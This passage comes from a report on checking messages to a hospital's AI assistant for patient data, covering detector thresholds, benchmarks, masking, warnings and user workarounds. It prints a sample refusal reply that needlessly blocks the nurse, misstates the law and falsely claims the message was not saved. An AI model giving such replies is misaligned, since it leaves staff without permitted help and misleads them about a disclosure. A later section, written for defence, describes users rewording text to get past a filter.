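| 0.5% | 49 | 229 | 79% | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 190 | 95% | 6 hours |

Precision also depends on how common forbidden inputs are. If only 20 of the 10,000 messages were forbidden, even the check with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of only 64%.

Test sets rarely have the same mix of forbidden and permitted messages as real traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) includes a Russian benchmark in which 79% of the examples contain personal data. A check with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on a set with that mix, compared with 27% on the hospital's messages. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's precision figure unless it knows what share of the test messages were forbidden.

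False alarms add up when a check looks for several kinds of data. Suppose it has twelve categories, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the false positives all fall on different messages, the check wrongly flags 1.2% of permitted messages. That is 118 false alarms a day instead of 10, and precision falls from 95% to about 60%. The total is lower if some of the false positives overlap. To keep the total at 0.1% even with no overlap, each category would have to average less than one false alarm a day. The hospital should ask vendors for the false-positive rate per message with every category it needs switched on.

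### What each mistake costs

The table above keeps recall at 90%, but a stricter threshold usually lowers it. Which threshold is best depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a message is forbidden, C_false the cost of flagging a permitted message, and C_miss the cost of letting a forbidden one through. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

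*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If users ignore some flags, C_miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented.

In a hypothetical example, a needless warning about a password takes one minute of a staff member's time, and a leaked password takes two hours of the IT department's time. If staff heed half of all warnings, a warning about a real password saves 60 minutes on average. The hospital should then warn when *p* exceeds 1/61, or about 1.6%.

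Refusing needs a higher threshold than warning because a mistaken refusal wastes more of the user's time. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a message and the user loses 20 minutes finding another way to do the task. That is 19 minutes more than the user would lose to a mistaken warning. If the message is forbidden, a refusal saves 60 minutes more than a warning, assuming that refusing always stops the leak. Refusing is therefore better than warning only when *p* exceeds 19/(19 + 60), or about 24%.

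We can use the same amounts of lost time to compare a detector's overall results at different settings. In the next table, an invented detector has three settings, and all 200 forbidden messages contain a password. The last two columns give the time saved each day after subtracting the time lost to false alarms.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Hours saved by warning | Hours saved by refusing |
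|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 140 | 277 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 179 | 344 |
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 182 | 217 |

Refusing works best at the middle setting. At the loose setting it catches ten more passwords, but 490 people lose 20 minutes each. Warning works better at the loose setting than at the middle one, but by less than three hours. That advantage would disappear if the extra warnings led staff to heed 49% of warnings instead of 50%. An administrator who is unsure how staff will react should therefore choose the middle setting for warnings too.

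### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector's score often isn't a probability. Perplexity warns that its detector's sensitivity score for a whole text is only about 0.02 to 0.12 even when the text is full of personal data. If the hospital set its refusal threshold at 0.24 on that score, it would refuse almost nothing.

The hospital can turn scores into probabilities by labelling a sample of messages, grouping those with similar scores, and counting the share of each group that is forbidden. If the sample's mix of messages differs from the traffic's, the hospital has to correct for the difference. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set in which half the messages are forbidden, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 2% of messages are forbidden, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so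 the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. In the password example above, that is enough for a warning but not for a refusal.

A single threshold for every kind of data can also be a mistake. In one of Perplexity's examples, the detector wrongly marks the letters "SSN" as an account number, with a probability of about 0.43. In another, it correctly marks a password, with a probability of 0.429. Any single threshold high enough to remove the error would also miss the password. The real account number in the second example had a probability of 0.963, so a threshold of 0.5 for account numbers and 0.4 for secrets would get both cases right. Two examples are too few to set thresholds by, however.

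### Thresholds set on real conversations

Hsu and Berlin compared their small detector for Cisco, described in an earlier section, with other detectors at the same false-positive rate. They set the thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share them for research. GPT-5 Mini labelled the conversations according to Cisco's written definitions of twelve categories. For each detector and category, Hsu and Berlin chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron, which they had relabelled with the same definitions.

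The table gives recall on AI4Privacy. The two GLiNER models are NVIDIA's and Fastino's. A dash means the detector has no category close enough to compare.

| Category | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.976 | 0.685 | 0.568 | – |
| Driving licence | 0.909 | – | 0.723 | – |
| Email | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Passport | 0.967 | – | 0.825 | – |
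| Phone | 0.904 | 0.808 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| Social security number | 0.923 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.637 | 0.395 | – |

All four detectors find nearly every email address at this setting. They differ most on numbers that could belong to several categories. NVIDIA's detector misses half of the social security numbers, and Fastino's misses six in ten tax numbers. Privacy Filter has the best recall for phone numbers, but Hsu and Berlin could compare only two of its categories, because its "account number" category covers many kinds of number.

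The detectors were closer on Nemotron. NVIDIA's detector beat Cisco's or came within about one percentage point of it in five of seven categories, probably because NVIDIA had trained it on another part of Nemotron. The largest gap was for IP addresses, where Cisco's recall was 0.986 and NVIDIA's was 0.721.

Across both benchmarks, Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. Cisco sells such security tools, and its researchers wrote the definitions, trained their detector on labels based on them, and judged every detector by the same labels, which favours their own model. But their detector also led in 9 of 14 comparisons under the benchmarks' original labels, which they never used in training, so bias in the labels can't explain the whole lead.

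Hsu and Berlin repeated the test at looser limits:

| Detector and category | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.25% | Recall at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, social security numbers | 0.923 | 0.949 | 0.970 |
| NVIDIA, social security numbers | 0.494 | 0.533 | 0.586 |
| Fastino, credit cards | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.815 |
| Fastino, bank routing codes (Nemotron) | 0.628 | 0.886 | 0.994 |

With a false alarm limit of 0.5% of permitted messages, Fastino's detector catches almost all routing codes, but at 0.1% it misses more than a third. NVIDIA's detector improves much less on social security numbers, so loosening its threshold would mostly add false alarms. If each of twelve categories has a 0.5% limit, up to 6% of permitted messages could be wrongly flagged, which for the hospital is 588 false alarms a day.

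A hospital's staff could get needless warnings more often than the 0.1% in this study suggests, because Hsu and Berlin count a flag as false only when the text contains no data of that category. They would count a flag on the hospital's public switchboard number as correct, but under the hospital's rule it is a false alarm. By their labels, phone numbers appear in 0.41% of WildChat conversations. If the hospital had the same share and all the numbers were public, a detector that found them all would raise about 41 false alarms a day from phone numbers alone, four times as many as the 0.1% limit suggests. Privacy Filter is designed to leave organisations' phone numbers unmarked, which would help here but also lowers its recall under Cisco's definition.

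An administrator can avoid labelling by limiting the total number of flags, but Hsu and Berlin found that this penalises detectors that find more real data, because correct flags also count towards the limit. The method failed with a limit of 0.1% of conversations, since phone numbers alone appear in four times that many. Several detectors also gave their maximum score to more conversations than the limit allowed, so no threshold could keep them within it.

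The study's other weakness is that it measures false-positive rates on real conversations but recall on synthetic ones. Real disclosures may be messier than the benchmark's, and WildChat users may write about very different things from hospital staff. Hsu and Berlin say other traffic may need new thresholds.

### One set of flags, two recall figures

Cisco's recall for social security numbers falls from 0.923 to 0.237 when the same detector output is scored against AI4Privacy's original labels. Hsu and Berlin's definitions require some evidence of what a number is, so relabelling removed the labels from between 59% and 86% of the marked texts in each of five categories, including social security numbers. A direct term such as "social security" or "SSN" appears in 62.3% of the texts that both sets of labels mark as containing a social security number, but in only 0.5% of the texts that the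 original labels alone mark.

The change in labels roughly accounts for the drop. Take 1,000 texts that contain a social security number according to the original labels. If Cisco's detector flags none of the texts that lose this label, the two recall figures imply that about 257 texts keep it. The detector flags 237 of those 257, a recall of 92%. Under the original labels, the other 743 texts also count as misses, so recall is only 23.7%. NVIDIA's detector, which was not trained on Cisco's labels, fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.494 to 0.126. The drop therefore comes from the labels rather than from something specific to Cisco's model.

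Relabelling can also lower a score. On Nemotron, the new definitions count an IP address inside a web address, which the original labels usually left out. NVIDIA's recall for IP addresses fell from 0.995 under the original labels to 0.721 under the new ones.

Neither the original labels nor the new ones are right for everyone. Hsu and Berlin reviewed the disputed AI4Privacy texts for which both of their AI judges preferred the original label. Most of these texts were inconclusive or had a national number format as their only clue, such as that of a Swiss social security number. A hospital in Zurich would want a warning about such a number, but the warning would count as a false alarm under the new labels.

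Differences in scope can distort scores even more. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten public datasets into one benchmark with 48 types of data, and all eight published systems it tests have an F1 below 0.14. The most precise one, which specialises in finance, has a precision of 0.699 and a recall of 0.021. No system covers more than a small fraction of the 48 types, so these scores don't show that the finance detector performs poorly on financial data. A hospital that forbids six types of data should test a detector on those six.

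### False alarms in long conversations

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of messages in a conversation. If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted messages, and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 20 permitted messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the check wrongly flags 0.1%, the chance is about 2%. Hsu and Berlin's rate is per conversation, so a hospital that checks each message separately can't compare its rate directly with theirs.

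In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published *PII-TRACE*, a benchmark for detecting personal data in multi-turn conversations. Hsu and Berlin cite its finding that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless traffic, which is why they set their thresholds on WildChat.

Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX* reports that the company's own detector had an F1 of about 95% on AI4Privacy, counted by character, but 53% on a different benchmark of 13,479 documents. Recall on the second benchmark was 75% and precision was 41%, so more than half of the characters the detector marked were not personal data according to the labels. We can't tell from this how many harmless messages it would flag, because some of those characters may be in messages that also contain real personal data. But the gap between the two F1 scores is a good reason not to choose a detector by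 its AI4Privacy score.

Misses can also be more common late in a conversation. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of chatbot conversations that users had shared, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the final quarter. People who share their chats may not behave like hospital staff, but a test that uses only opening messages could overlook most of what people disclose. One version of Perplexity's detector ignores everything after the first 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) but still returns a normal result. If the hospital submits a whole conversation as one text, the detector may never process the final quarter, so the software has to split long texts into overlapping pieces first.

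### A test protocol

The hospital can find out most of what it needs from its own messages, in seven steps.

1. **Sample real traffic.** The sample should contain whole conversations from different departments, including long ones and uploaded files. Synthetic data is a risky substitute. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detection of personal data for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Some of the classifiers that the team trained on a model's internal activations carried over from synthetic to real data much better than others did. The hospital should tell staff about the test beforehand, keep the sample on its own servers, and delete it afterwards, because it will contain the very data that the rule protects.

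2. **Add forbidden messages and harmless lookalikes.** If 2% of messages are forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20. A check that catches 18 of them has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. With 200 forbidden messages, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%. The hospital can write the extra ones about invented patients, and pair each with a permitted message that resembles it, such as a letter with placeholders instead of names, an order number as long as a card number, or a note that contains the switchboard's number. It should report the results on these added messages separately. Lookalikes are much rarer in real traffic, so the share of them that the check flags is not the share of ordinary messages that it will flag.

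3. **Have two people label every message.** They should work separately, with the written rule in front of them, and then discuss their disagreements, as the annotators of the *GLiNER Guard* benchmark did. Overall agreement is a misleading measure here. If each person marks a different 1% of the messages as forbidden, they agree on 98% of all messages but on none of the forbidden ones. The hospital should instead count how often both marked a message that at least one of them marked. If that share is low, the rule is probably too vague for software to apply, and rewriting it will help more than moving the threshold.

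4. **Choose the thresholds on one part of the labelled messages and measure the results on the rest.** When Hsu and Berlin tested how exactly detectors mark an item, they used 20% of each benchmark to choose thresholds and 80% to measure. If the hospital uses the same messages for both, the threshold will suit the accidents of that sample and the results will look too good.

5. **Run the check in simulation.** It processes live messages and records what it would have flagged, without showing users anything, as Microsoft Purview's simulation mode does. Counting false alarms is cheap at this stage because they all occur among the flagged messages. In the example with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, two people would read 229 messages a day, not 10,000. Finding misses is harder, because the 20 missed messages are hidden among 9,771 that passed. A random thousand of those would contain about two.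 The hospital can find more by reading mainly messages that scored just below the threshold or that a different detector flags. It then has to weight each message by how many unread ones it represents. A few hundred messages can't establish a very low false-positive rate either. Even if the check raises no false alarms at all, it takes about 3,000 permitted messages to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

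6. **Report the results by data type, language and user group.** An average can hide a group for whom the check works badly. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 49 daily false alarms fall on the billing department, which sends 200 permitted messages a day full of invoice numbers. Its false-positive rate is 15%, while everyone else's is 0.2%. Recall can vary just as much. Hsu and Berlin compared languages on card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels marked. Cisco's detector found all of them in English and Dutch, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's found 41% in Hindi. A lower threshold for one language may help, if the hospital has enough permitted messages in that language to count the extra false alarms.

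7. **Repeat the test after every change to the model, the detector or the policy.** A threshold belongs to one version of one detector. Perplexity found that compressing its detector to 8 bits per number made almost no difference to its scores, but that compressing it to 4 bits made it unusable. A vendor could make such a change to save memory without mentioning it. The hospital should keep a fixed set of labelled messages to detect changes in the software, and add a fresh sample each time to detect changes in what staff send. It also has to relabel the fixed set when a rule changes. On 3 March, when the hospital announces that it is buying the Harbour clinic, every test message about the purchase becomes permitted, and a check that still flags them is raising false alarms.

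## Choosing what happens after a flag

Software can do one of six things with a flagged message. The choice depends partly on how likely the flag is to be right, under the cost rule in the previous section. It also depends on where the check runs, because a check that runs after the AI company has received the message is too late to prevent disclosure to the company.

| Action | What it prevents | What it costs the user | When it fits |
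|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Any further use of the data, and the disclosure itself if the check runs before sending | The task stops, and a mistaken refusal blocks permitted work | A written rule clearly covers the input |
| Warn and let the user continue | Disclosures by people who would have stopped if they had noticed | A few seconds, and some attention to later warnings | The input may be permitted, and the user can find out |
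| Ask for a reason | Some careless overrides | Typing or choosing an answer | The rule has exceptions, and somebody reads the reasons |
| Mask the data and proceed | Exposure of whatever the detector finds | A worse answer if the task needs the masked data | The task doesn't depend on who the people are |
| Route to an approved system | Disclosure to a company that may not have the data | A change of tool, and perhaps a weaker model | Such a system exists and the user has access to it |
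| Log silently | Nothing at the time | No interruption, but a loss of trust if staff didn't know | A trial period that the institution has announced |

Asking the user for a reason is the option most likely to disappoint, because the assistant can't check the answer and the answer may add patient data to the log. For example, a nurse might type "Mrs Jorritsma's son needs it by four". A short menu of permitted reasons keeps such details out of the log, but if nobody reads the answers, staff will soon learn that they can pick any reason.

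One message can call for several actions. A filter on the hospital's own servers could mask a patient's name, block a password, and forward the rest of the letter.

### Two replies to one letter

Suppose the nurse pastes the letter about Fenna Jorritsma, the invented patient from an earlier section, into the hospital's general assistant. A bad reply would be:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Sharing the medical details of Fenna Jorritsma, born 14 March 1951, is against the law. Don't worry, your message has not been saved.

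This reply puts the patient's name and birth date into the chat history a second time. It cites the law, although the assistant only knows about a hospital rule. It gives the nurse no way to finish the letter, so the nurse may well finish it in a personal account. The last sentence is the most harmful, because it is probably false and removes the reason to report what happened. A better reply would be:

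> I haven't rewritten this letter because Rule 4 of the hospital's AI policy doesn't allow information about identifiable patients in this assistant. Your message contains a patient's name, birth date, patient number and address, and a relative's email address and card number. You can start a new chat and paste the letter with placeholders for those details, keeping any medical information that doesn't point to one person. I'll put the text into plain language, and you can fill in the blanks afterwards. This assistant has already received your message, and the chat history contains a copy, so you should tell the privacy officer before you delete the chat. You should also change the portal password that was in your message now.

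The better reply names the kinds of data without repeating the data, so the nurse can find the details to remove or point out that the patient is invented.

A model has no information about what happens to a message outside the conversation, so the deployer has to explain in the system prompt how messages are stored. Without that explanation, the assistant should state that it has received the text and has no information about how long anyone will keep it. If a filter on the hospital's servers stopped the letter, the AI company has not received it. The filter should display this as fixed text, since the model never processed the letter and can't write the reply.

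### Cleaning up afterwards

The nurse should report the disclosure before deleting the chat, because the privacy officer needs to know what kinds of data the chat contained, how many people the data concerned, which account received it and when. Without those details, the hospital may be unable to inform the people affected, as Eindhoven's council found. Speed also matters because the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

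Institutions may want to skip this step when the harm seems small. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI use and critical infrastructure, participants reported uploads to public AI tools more often than any other kind of incident. One participant said an incident raised no compliance issue because it involved no customer data, but described the information as something they "would rather never be in an outside tool". The hospital should decide in advance which disclosures staff have to report, because otherwise each department will decide for itself.

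Deleting the chat may not delete the data. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that providers can keep chats that human reviewers have read even after the user deletes them. One provider may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and its safety classifier's scores for seven. The privacy officer should ask the provider for written confirmation of deletion and record the request, even if the provider doesn't reply.

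Chat software normally sends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so the letter reaches the model again whenever the nurse continues the same conversation. That is why the better reply asks for a new chat. Some assistants also save facts about the user for later conversations, and the deployer should stop them from saving anything from a flagged message. Users can't easily do this themselves. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that, of ten students shown a shortcut for turning off a simulated chatbot's memory, only two used it, and both were unsure what it would do.

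The hospital's log should contain the rule number, the types of data, the time and the action taken, but not the letter's text. If investigators need the letter, the privacy officer can obtain it from the patient's record.

### Masking only what the task doesn't need

Masking lets the user finish the task, but hiding too much can ruin the answer. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this trade-off with 2,842 samples. It is separate from PIIBench, the merged benchmark in the previous section. Each sample combines a description full of personal data with a question, and labels mark which data the question needs. For example, if someone asks whether a candidate suits a senior research post, the model needs the candidate's education and work history but not the phone number.

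Shen and colleagues compared three strategies on 200 descriptions, with GPT-4o answering the questions:

| Strategy | Privacy score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mask all personal data | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Mask only what the question doesn't need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The privacy score is the share of personal data that the strategy hides. The utility score compares each answer with the answer to the unmasked text, so masking nothing always scores 1.00. The 17% of personal data left visible is not necessarily a failure, because even perfect selective masking would leave visible the items a question needs. In the benchmark's two main sets, a question needs about two of the eight items in a description of one person, or two of the thirteen in a description of two people.

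The benchmark puts full masking at a disadvantage because the researchers built every question around at least one item of personal data. A plain-language version of a discharge letter needs the diagnosis but not the patient's name or number, so masking all the identifiers would harm it much less. The benchmark also treats data as acceptable to reveal whenever the task needs it, but the hospital's rule for the general assistant has no such exception. Selective masking therefore suits a tool like the hospital's referral assistant, where patient data is permitted but staff should enter no more than necessary.

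Models were much worse at choosing what to leave visible than at finding personal data. The table gives F1 scores on descriptions of one person.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and classify the personal data | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Pick out what the question needs | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Pick it out from a supplied list of all the personal data | 0.84 | 0.77 | – |

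Combining several attempts at the second task raised GPT-4o's score to 0.72. Shen and colleagues also chose 200 samples for their length and density of personal data. GPT-4o's best score on these without a supplied list was 0.46, while people scored about 0.90. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do much better. The small model's weakness still matters because an institution that masks data before sending it may have to do this on modest hardware.

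In the last row, the small model only has to choose from a list of the personal data, and its score nearly doubles. Running a detector first to produce that list may be an easy improvement, but it would help less than in this test, where the list was complete and correct. An F1 score also combines two errors with different consequences. Masking a needed item gives the user a poor answer, which they can notice and fix, while leaving an unneeded item visible exposes someone's personal data, usually without anyone noticing.

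### Removing, replacing and restoring

A mask can remove an item, replace it with a label such as "[NAME]", or substitute an invented value. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared removal with invented values on 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the altered prompts, and a separate model scored the answers.

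For health information in requests to carry out a specific task, removal scored 14 points higher than replacement. Liu and colleagues explain that the model treats an invented illness as a fact and solves the wrong problem. If a filter changed "clotting disorder" to "asthma" in the nurse's letter, the family would get a clear but completely wrong explanation. Replacement scored slightly higher when the user wanted empathy about a health problem (by 1.6 points) or a worked financial calculation (by 1.3), since the model can still demonstrate the method with a made-up figure. The individual figures are uncertain because the points have no natural unit and the 384 prompts cover 42 combinations of task and data type, but the danger of inventing medical facts is plausible even without them.

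Names are different, because the model often needs only to tell people apart. One of the students in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues kept the real names in a car contract for this reason, and others gave up on fake names when they found that the tool gave everyone the same one. A consistent pseudonym solves the problem. McMurray and Tirmazi (2025), in *Whistledown*, describe a system that works this way for Dorcha, a company that sells AI security software. It has four steps:

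1. Software on the user's device or the company's servers compares each word with a compressed list of names. A small model then checks the matches in context, so that "So" counts as a name in "My friend So fell down the hill" but not in "So I fell down the hill".
2. It replaces each name with a pseudonym and remembers the pair. If "Mary" becomes "Lily", she stays "Lily" for the whole conversation.
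3. It sends the altered text to the AI company.
4. It restores the real names in the reply, so the user sees "Mary" throughout.

The AI company gets coherent text without the names, and the user doesn't have to fill in any blanks. For names, this could give the hospital most of the benefit of both full and selective masking.

Whistledown adds random noise to numbers and dates, though users can choose to black out numbers such as phone and card numbers instead. In one example, (555) 987-6543 became (555) 987-6673. McMurray and Tirmazi describe restoring names but not altered dates, so a discharge letter might come back with the wrong date for a blood test. A hospital should instead use placeholders that software can replace with the exact original values.

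The evidence for Whistledown is thin. The whitepaper includes no user study and does not measure how good the answers are. It reports that on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the system added 1.2 to 1.4 seconds of delay for a 59-word sentence, and that it processes the sentences of a longer text in parallel. McMurray and Tirmazi also acknowledge that someone who knows about a missed deadline at a particular company could identify the colleague in a story even if the colleague's name is changed.

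The rest of a conversation can reveal personal details even without names. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one model play people with known profiles in 240 chats about mental health and told it to keep personal details private. Another model then tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and depression severity, from each chat. It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. The people were simulated, and the model inferred attributes rather than identities. Still, a hospital shouldn't describe a masked conversation as anonymous.

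### Local gatekeepers and approved systems

A gatekeeper is a small model on the user's own machine that rewrites a message before a larger model in the cloud receives it. Unlike a mask, it can rephrase a whole sentence. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) tested two gatekeepers, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. The 39 participants, students and staff at a university, each wrote three health questions per gatekeeper, included invented private details, and rated the system after every answer.

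Participants strongly agreed that the gatekeeper had removed their private information and kept the meaning of the question. They rated the delay slightly lower but still found it acceptable. Their opinions were fairly well informed, since they had invented the details and could read the rewritten question, but Uzor and colleagues did not count how many details got through. In a separate simulation with questions from health forums, the delay stayed within a few seconds, though this was on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. In early trials, the gatekeepers sometimes added information that nobody had asked for. That is a serious fault in a medical letter, so the user should see the rewritten text before it is sent.

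Routing avoids rewriting by sending the whole task to a system that is permitted to handle it. For the nurse, this might be a model on the hospital's own servers. The filter should pass the letter on directly, because a nurse who has to open another tool, log in and paste everything again may not bother. Whether the answer will be worse depends on the hardware. *Need to Know* (2026), a test of local rewriting on 1,600 general and medical questions, uses the answers of small local models as its lower bound for quality. This lower bound is reasonable for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on a laptop, but a hospital that can run a large current open model would lose much less quality.

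Even if the text stays inside the building, the wrong person may be able to read it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines software for running models on consumer machines and finds that confidentiality also depends on how long the software keeps prompts, where it stores them, and how well it separates users. On a shared ward computer, poor separation could let the next person open the nurse's letter. An approved system therefore needs its own rules for storage and deletion.

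### Whether warnings change what people do

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) is the largest of three recent experiments on privacy warnings in chatbots. A chatbot interviewed 188 people, randomly assigned to three groups, about their use of AI in job interviews. After the interview, one group could edit the transcript with help from an AI model that underlined personal data and offered a placeholder or vaguer wording. The second group could edit freely without suggestions, and the third could not edit.

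| Group | People | Personal data items per message at the end | Change through editing | Participants who removed some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions | 60 | 0.107 | −41.2% | 71.2% |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | +2.6% | 22.6% |
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | – | – |

Telling people that they could remove personal data had almost no effect, and some of them added more. Showing them exactly which words contained personal data and offering a one-click fix led them to remove two fifths of it. The two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, with average ratings of 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, so users' ratings are a poor measure of whether a privacy feature helps them.

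The suggestions worked less well for participants with more personal data in their transcripts. Those with the least removed 62% of it, and those with the most removed 36%. The setting also favoured following the suggestions, because participants were protecting themselves, they had finished the conversation, and the edits didn't make any task harder. A nurse with a waiting family is deciding about someone else's data and needs the answer now. The hospital example in an earlier section assumed that users heed half of all warnings, which may be optimistic, but the result isn't very sensitive to that assumption. If users heeded 41%, the probability above which a warning is worthwhile would rise only from about 9% to about 11%.

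The ten computer science students in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues had a task to finish, so their situation was closer to the nurse's. They used a simulated ChatGPT to summarise emails and search contracts full of invented personal data. In the first session, which had no warnings, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel intercepted each message before it left the browser, listed the personal data and offered to mask it, but the student could send the message anyway. Three students masked everything the panel flagged, five masked some of it, and two masked nothing, though one of those two hardly used the chatbot.

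The students' reasons help explain when a warning works. Most kept data that they thought the task needed. One masked everything because the panel made it easy, but said they normally wouldn't. Students also disagreed about whose data deserved more care. One admitted to protecting their own details more than other people's, which is the opposite of what a hospital needs. The panel was designed not to flag bank account and insurance numbers, and only one student looked for such data and removed it. Four others noticed it, or suspected that the panel had missed something, and did nothing. This is small but direct evidence that users can take the lack of a warning as permission to share data.

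The session with the panel always came second, so practice may account for some of the change. In a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers surveyed participants before the sessions and at least a week afterwards. The surveys measured what people thought and intended, but not what they later typed into a real chatbot.

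*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study and the least encouraging. It gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. The extension placed a small notice under a reply when the exchange raised one of fourteen concerns, including flattery, overconfidence and private information. Nearly all participants reported greater awareness of the risks, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in any visible way. The notices blocked nothing and appeared only after the chatbot had answered, which is too late to prevent a disclosure. The extension also sends the conversation to a second AI company for checking, so a hospital that copied the design would disclose the letter to two companies.

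A general notice is weaker still. IAPP found that, among assistants, only Gemini had a prominent warning against entering confidential information. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that such labels can't solve the problem while the product keeps encouraging people to confide in it, and that they risk shifting responsibility onto users.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens after months of warnings, but older research on web browsers and hospital software gives some idea. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed browser telemetry on more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People don't ignore every warning, and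 the gap between the two browsers suggests that design and frequency matter a great deal.

In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the software often warned about drug combinations that the doctor had chosen deliberately. A hospital therefore can't tell from its override rate whether its staff are careless or its alerts are poor. Someone has to read a sample of the overridden alerts and judge them.

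In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians disregard automated reminders, using records from 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient visit, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no evidence that responses to a new alert declined with time alone. If the same holds for AI assistants, a hospital can keep its warnings effective by making them rare and not repeating them. Once the hospital's buyer has confirmed that a supplier allows AI use of its price list, the assistant shouldn't ask again on every turn, but it should ask when the buyer uploads a different supplier's document.

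## How users get around a refusal

After the hospital's assistant refuses the discharge letter, the nurse still has to write to the family. The nurse can change the text and try again, use AI on a personal account or phone, or write to the family without AI. The table shows which of the four checks can still work in each case.

| What the nurse does | Check on the device | Check on the network | Filter before the hospital's assistant | Model |
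|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the text and tries again | Inspects the new text | Inspects it if the hospital decrypts traffic | Inspects it | The hospital's assistant, which has the rule |
| Opens a personal account on a hospital computer | Inspects the text | Inspects it if the hospital decrypts traffic | Receives nothing | A model without the hospital's rule |
| Uses a personal phone | None | At most detects which site the phone contacts, and only on the hospital's wifi | Receives nothing | A model without the hospital's rule |
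| Writes the letter without AI | Nothing to inspect | Nothing to inspect | Nothing to inspect | Nothing to inspect |

Changing the text is often what the hospital wants, because a nurse who replaces all the identifying details with placeholders has followed the rule. But one who deletes only the patient's name, and leaves in a rare disease and a small village, may get past the filter and still break the rule. Detectors also miss more items when the formatting is unusual. The model could compare the two versions if the nurse stayed in the same chat, but the refusal in the previous section included a request to start a new one. The hospital can make up for this by reading a sample of the messages that users send within a few minutes of a refusal.

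Writing the letter without AI is the right outcome if the task needs data that no approved system may have. If the refusal was a false alarm, the hospital loses the time that AI would have saved, and no log records the loss. A written policy can also lead people to avoid AI for permitted tasks. Goldman (2025), in *Everyone's using AI at work. Here's how companies can keep data safe*, reports that the password company 1Password told its staff to use approved AI tools and listed unacceptable uses. Its security chief said the wording made many employees overly cautious.

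### What people admit in surveys

Researchers use the term "shadow AI" for the use of AI systems without the institution's approval. Most surveys of shadow AI cover which tools people use, so there is little evidence on how often people reword a refused message.

Hale's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* and Udinmwen's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, both published in June 2026, reported that two thirds of office workers had used AI tools against their employers' rules. Both stories describe the same survey, PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). Wakefield Research ran the survey in April for PagerDuty, a software company. It questioned 1,250 office workers outside IT in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

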